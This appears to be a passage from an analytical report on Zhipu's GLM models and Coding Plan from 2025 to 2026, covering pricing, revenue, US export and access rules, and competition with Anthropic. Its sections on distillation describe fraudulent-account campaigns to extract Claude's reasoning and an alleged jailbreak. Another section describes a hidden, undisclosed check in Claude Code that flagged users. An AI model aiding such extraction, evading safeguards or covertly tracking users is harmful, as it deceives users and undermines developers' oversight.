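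A light user who never reaches the limit now saves only about $2 a month by choosing Lite over Claude Pro, and gives up access to Claude. Heavy users still had a good reason to choose Lite in April, when PG put its limits at roughly three times those of Claude Pro. Lite's price per unit of use was then about 30% of Anthropic's, compared with 10% at the full launch price. The saving on direct API use was larger. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* lists GLM-5 at $1 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens, against $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.6.

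### Revenue, margins and losses

Zhipu's two results announcements give these figures, in millions of yuan.

| | First half 2025 | Full year 2025 | First half 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 190.9 | 724.3 | 953.9 |
| Cloud and API sales | 29.1 | 190.4 | 825.2 |
| Installed models | 161.8 | 534.0 | 128.7 |
| Gross margin on cloud and API | −0.4% | 18.9% | 24.6% |
| Gross margin overall | 50.0% | 41.0% | 26.4% |
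| Net loss | 2,357.9 | 4,718.2 | 2,072.0 |

Zhipu's cloud and API sales were 161.3 million yuan in the second half of 2025 (the full-year figure minus the first half), when it released GLM-4.5 and the Coding Plan. These sales grew fivefold again in the next six months. The overall margin fell because Zhipu earns less per yuan of sales from online access than from installation.

Zhipu's loss shrank in 2026 in large part because it stopped recording large accounting losses on shares with special rights that it had sold to investors. Those rights ended when it listed in January. Excluding those losses and share-based pay, its loss grew by 12%, to 1,964 million yuan. Research cost 2,131 million yuan, more than ten times the gross profit from cloud and API sales.

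Zhipu also said its cost of producing a token had fallen by 80% since the start of the year, while its average API price had roughly doubled. If both changes had applied to all its sales for the whole period, the margin on cloud and API sales would have been above 90%. The actual margin was 24.6%, so most of the saving must have come late or applied to only some of its computing.

The Coding Plan probably brought in a small part of the 825 million yuan. At 56 yuan a month each, 242,000 subscribers would pay about 81 million yuan in six months, or a tenth of the total. Higher prices and new customers would raise that share, but most of the money seems to have come from companies paying for API use. Zhipu recorded only 99.6 million yuan of its revenue for the half as earned over time, which is how companies usually account for subscriptions. That fits the estimate, though Zhipu may account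 for the plan differently.

### Did the ownership rule cause the growth?

Anthropic's ownership rule probably caused only a small part of the demand. Anthropic gave up business worth $200 million a year, on the low estimate. If Zhipu had won all of it at a seventh of Anthropic's price, it would have gained about 96 million yuan in the first half of 2026, or 12% of its cloud and API sales. With $300 million of lost business and a fifth of the price, the share would be 24%. The firms' use would probably have grown over the year, which raises the maximum possible gain, but Zhipu also had to share their business with other suppliers.

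Zhipu says that every sharp rise in its revenue followed an improvement in its models. The company has an interest in that explanation, but the dates of the shortages support it. Zhipu began rationing in January, a month after releasing GLM-4.7 and more than four months after Anthropic's rule, and demand exceeded supply again when GLM-5 came out. Low prices also helped, particularly in the first months, though sales kept growing after Zhipu had raised its prices several times.

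The rule did not change whether most programmers in the United States and China were allowed to use Claude. The chief executive of Baseten, an American company that runs AI models for its customers, told CNBC that American developers were moving to GLM-4.7 for practical reasons and cared little where it came from. Publicity around the rule may have made some programmers in China more nervous about their unofficial Claude accounts and more willing to pay for GLM, but nobody has measured this effect.

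The best evidence that the cutoff affected demand for GLM comes from large companies. Zhipu said that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent connected GLM-5 to their own services within 24 hours of its release, and that nine of China's ten biggest internet companies used GLM. Their foreign subsidiaries were among the customers that Anthropic had cut off. But Alibaba and Tencent also resell other developers' models through their clouds, and would have wanted a popular new one even without the cutoff. Sales to Chinese-owned firms in Singapore before and after 5 September 2025 would be a much better test, but Zhipu has not published them.

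## Tighter access, copying accusations and a rival coding tool, November 2025 to December 2026

ByteDance removed Claude from the international version of its AI programming tool, Trae, in early November 2025, two months after Anthropic's ownership rule took effect. Chang and Hsiao, in *Anthropic bans Chinese-controlled entities from accessing Claude models*, linked the removal to the rule. Trae operates from Singapore, which made it the kind of foreign subsidiary Anthropic had in mind. Tencent's coding tool also dropped Claude, according to GMT8 Press' *Byte and Tencent's AI programming tools have both removed the Claude model* (2025).

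Trae's notice to users listed GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 as alternatives to Claude, but no GLM model. Some of Claude's work in Trae therefore probably went to OpenAI and Google, which were still supplying ByteDance's foreign business.

Anthropic's older location restrictions also affected Western companies. Bork reported in *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code* that Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase had cut off their Hong Kong bankers' access to Claude because the banks read the terms strictly.

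Anthropic also began to demand proof of identity from some users. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), the company can require it when it detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. An identity check doesn't reveal who owns a person's employer, so it enforces limits on location better than it enforces the ownership rule. Anthropic reported that access from China continued through resellers despite these measures.

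### The distillation accusations before September 2026

Anthropic made its first detailed accusations of distillation on 23 February 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, but did not name Zhipu.

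In April the White House science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, made a similar charge in a memo to federal agencies, accusing mostly China-based actors of copying American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June Anthropic wrote to leading members of the Senate Banking Committee about Alibaba. Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June, Bork reported.

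### The case against Zhipu

In a joint cybersecurity advisory on 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused Zhipu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun of making distillation the "critical core" of their model development.

The charge against Zhipu is much shorter than those against DeepSeek and Moonshot. The agencies wrote that by mid-2026 Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and from Claude Opus 4.8. The purpose was to develop chain-of-thought reasoning, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). This step-by-step reasoning, which a model writes before its answer, is valuable training material because it contains the method as well as the result.

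The charge identifies the models and the skill but includes no account records or sample exchanges that an outsider could check. The agencies also wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld pointed out that this was an inference and that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction.

Anthropic published more detail two days later, when it accused seven Chinese developers of distilling Claude, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The table gives Anthropic's counts for five of them. The daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume their activity lasted all three months.

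| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic said that Zhipu had used 273 fraudulent accounts over ten days to collect reasoning from Opus 4.8 and prepare it for training GLM. It also accused Zhipu of using Claude to grade model answers, filter training data and write practice tasks. Zhipu allegedly tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable 5 before GLM-5.3 came out in August. Anthropic said its safeguards had made Zhipu give up and turn to the older Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model.

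These figures are specific, and Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence. But Anthropic competes with Zhipu and was lobbying Congress for action against distillation. The agencies' advisory may not independently confirm Anthropic's claims, since Caixin Global reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had strongly promoted the investigation.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese developers, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, according to *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (Deccan Chronicle,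 2026).

The ministry answered only part of the complaint. The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique but objected to companies using it on models whose owners had forbidden it. Some American companies also worried about a broad crackdown. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others had signed a letter asking policymakers to address unlawful extraction through targeted legal and commercial measures, Caixin Global reported.

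### How much distillation explains GLM's quality

The public evidence against Zhipu covers only the middle of 2026. By then the GLM Coding Plan had hundreds of thousands of subscribers, and GLM-4.7 and GLM-5 had each caused a shortage. Zhipu may have distilled Claude earlier without Anthropic noticing, but neither Anthropic nor the agencies have published evidence of it.

GLM-5.2 is harder to judge. Zhipu released its parameters on 16 June, and Anthropic counted exchanges in June and July. Some of the material may have arrived in time for the last stage of training, but anything Zhipu collected after the release can only have helped later models such as GLM-5.3.

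If each of the 3.4 million exchanges yielded 5,000 tokens, Zhipu would have collected 17 billion tokens. It had prepared 23 trillion for GLM-4.5, according to KrASIA's *Inside Z.ai’s turnaround after falling behind in enterprise AI*, so the Claude material would be less than 0.1% of that. But developers use such material late in training, when a small amount of good reasoning can change a model considerably. Anthropic said its own experiments had produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers had collected.

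Zhipu also did engineering that it could not have copied from Claude's answers. Tech Buzz China Insider describes a method in GLM-5.2 that reuses some calculations across groups of four layers, which cuts the computation per token by a factor of about 2.9 at the maximum input length. This method made it practical to train the model on long tasks that filled its million-token input, as Zhipu did, though Claude's answers could have supplied examples for that training.

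CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. It rated the model's overall ability equal to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. That six-month gap could mean that Zhipu was copying American models or developing its own with fewer chips.

The most useful clue came in November, when Zhipu missed its target date for GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that tougher safeguards against distillation were partly to blame (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). If that is right, Zhipu had come to rely on American models enough that losing them slowed it down. But this is one anonymous account, and Zhipu still released GLM-5.4 that month.

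Distillation probably improved GLM's reasoning in 2026 and saved Zhipu time. But the public evidence about Zhipu shows a few weeks of heavy use by a company that already had a competitive model, and "critical core" is too strong a description of that.

### The June 2026 order

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

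The government acted on national security grounds after learning of an alleged jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Quartz reported that Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was and argued that models already on the market, such as GPT-5.5, had the same abilities. The department lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to a small group.

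The ownership rule had cut off Chinese-controlled companies, but the June order applied equally to a French engineer in Paris and a Chinese one, and in practice it took the models away from Americans too. The order gave people with no connection to China a reason to want a model that Washington couldn't shut off.

Zhipu presented GLM-5.2 as that model. Around the time of the order, the company announced that it would release the model's parameters within days, and said that "cutting-edge intelligence should not belong to only a few". Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep running it whatever its developer or a government later decides. Coding Plan subscribers don't have that protection, because they use the model on Zhipu's servers.

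Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 48% on Monday 15 June before losing some of the gain. The order, the new model and positive analyst coverage, which Quartz mentions, are all plausible causes. JPMorgan raised its target price for the shares from HK$950 to HK$1,400 that day, and Bank of America began covering the company with a "buy" rating.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong, also stood to gain from the order, but its shares rose only 7.4%. This suggests that news about Zhipu itself drove most of Zhipu's 48% rise. The comparison is rough, though, and JPMorgan had lowered its view of MiniMax the same day, which probably held MiniMax's shares back.

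Investors on 15 June were buying on the announcement and Zhipu's earlier record. Enthusiasm in Silicon Valley can't explain the jump because it came later, on the weekend of 20 and 21 June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

Competition soon drove the shares down by almost as much as they had risen. They fell 40% in two days in July after Moonshot released Kimi K3, according to Gordon (2026) in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*.

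### Chinese models on OpenRouter

OpenRouter, an American service that lets developers switch between more than 400 models, publishes usage figures for each. In the last week of June, its users sent 25 trillion tokens through Chinese models, more than double the figure for late May and 78% more than through American ones. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* linked the surge to the June order. Gordon reported that in one week of July, Chinese models accounted for 57% of the tokens American companies used on the service.

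The order can't have started the trend. Chinese models led every week for the 19 weeks to 6 September, according to Chen and Li, so the unbroken lead began at the end of April, more than six weeks before the order. The lead also lasted long after Fable 5 returned. The shutdown may have sped up the change, but GLM-5.2 came out in the same weeks and companies were already trying to cut costs. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said moving work to GLM and Kimi, along with other steps, had nearly halved the company's spending on AI.

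OpenRouter's figures also cover only part of the market. Its users are mainly engineers, who switch models more readily than most customers. The data exclude companies that buy directly from Anthropic or through a large cloud provider, as well as Coding Plan subscribers who connect straight to Zhipu.

Token counts are also a poor measure of revenue. GLM-5.2 cost about a fifth as much to use as Opus 4.8. If that were the typical price gap, American models would still have earned 2.8 times as much as Chinese ones in the last week of June.

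### The hidden check in Claude Code

At the end of June, a Reddit user revealed that Claude Code had been secretly checking for connections to China. It looked for signs that the user was in China and for Chinese companies in the base URL, the address users set for its requests. It then marked the text of its requests in a way that Anthropic could read but users wouldn't notice. Anthropic had not mentioned the check in its release notes, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*.

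Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, said the check was an experiment from March against unauthorized resellers and distillation. He said the team had since built stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the check. Anthropic removed it within days.

The explanation fits how the check worked, because a request that a reseller passed on to Claude would carry the mark to Anthropic. A GLM subscriber's requests normally went only to Zhipu, so Anthropic would have learned little about the Coding Plan from the check. It was still a serious breach of trust, because programmers give Claude Code access to their files and let it run commands. The Reddit user also argued that skilled attackers could easily avoid the check, which would leave mostly ordinary users under observation.

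On 8 July a vulnerability database run by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned of a "backdoor" in the affected versions. It said these versions could send out location and identity details without consent, and advised companies to remove or update them. "Backdoor" usually means a hidden way into a computer, and nobody had shown that the check provided one. Alibaba banned its staff from using any Anthropic products from 10 July and told them to use its own coding tool, Qoder. Anthropic replied that it had never permitted the use of Claude Code in China, Bork reported.

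These reactions were awkward for Zhipu too, because a company that bans Claude Code also stops its programmers from using GLM inside it, even though GLM requests don't go to Anthropic.

### ZCode

Zhipu already had an alternative in ZCode, its own harness for GLM-5.2, which it launched on 1 July, the day Fable 5 returned. It gave existing subscribers 50% more quota and offered new ZCode users five million free tokens, according to *Zhipu AI’s new tool turns GLM-5.2 into agent amid Anthropic rivalry* (Shen, 2026). Zhipu can't have built the tool in response to a discovery made only days earlier, but the timing helped. Zixuan Li, Zhipu's head of global operations, credited the "incredible open developer community" whose work ZCode built on.

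Until then, many subscribers had used Zhipu's model through Claude Code, which its competitor Anthropic could change at any time. If Anthropic had stopped Claude Code from connecting to any other servers, Zhipu would have had to move those subscribers to another tool at short notice. With ZCode, Zhipu controls both the model and the coding tool, so it can add a feature to both at the same time.

Having its own harness could also help Zhipu improve GLM. A model works best with the tools and instructions it was trained with, and those in Claude Code were written for Claude. Zhipu can now train GLM with the tools ZCode provides, and with users' permission it could learn from the tasks GLM fails at.

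The Coding Plan also worked in Cline and other tools, so Zhipu was never completely dependent on Claude Code. Zhipu still has to persuade programmers to give up a program they know for ZCode, and it has not said how many have switched. Those who do become more dependent on Zhipu, because leaving GLM may then mean learning a new tool, whereas a Claude Code user can leave by changing a few settings.

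### New limits on computing abroad

ZCode did not reduce Zhipu's need for chips, and the United States tightened its restrictions again in the autumn. Since 19 November 2026, data centres outside the United States have needed a licence to supply Chinese AI companies with more than a set amount of computing power. One person told Reuters that the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later.

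Constantin considers Moonshot more exposed because it rents computing power abroad to train its models. Zhipu has its new data centre in China, though only part of it was operating by late November.
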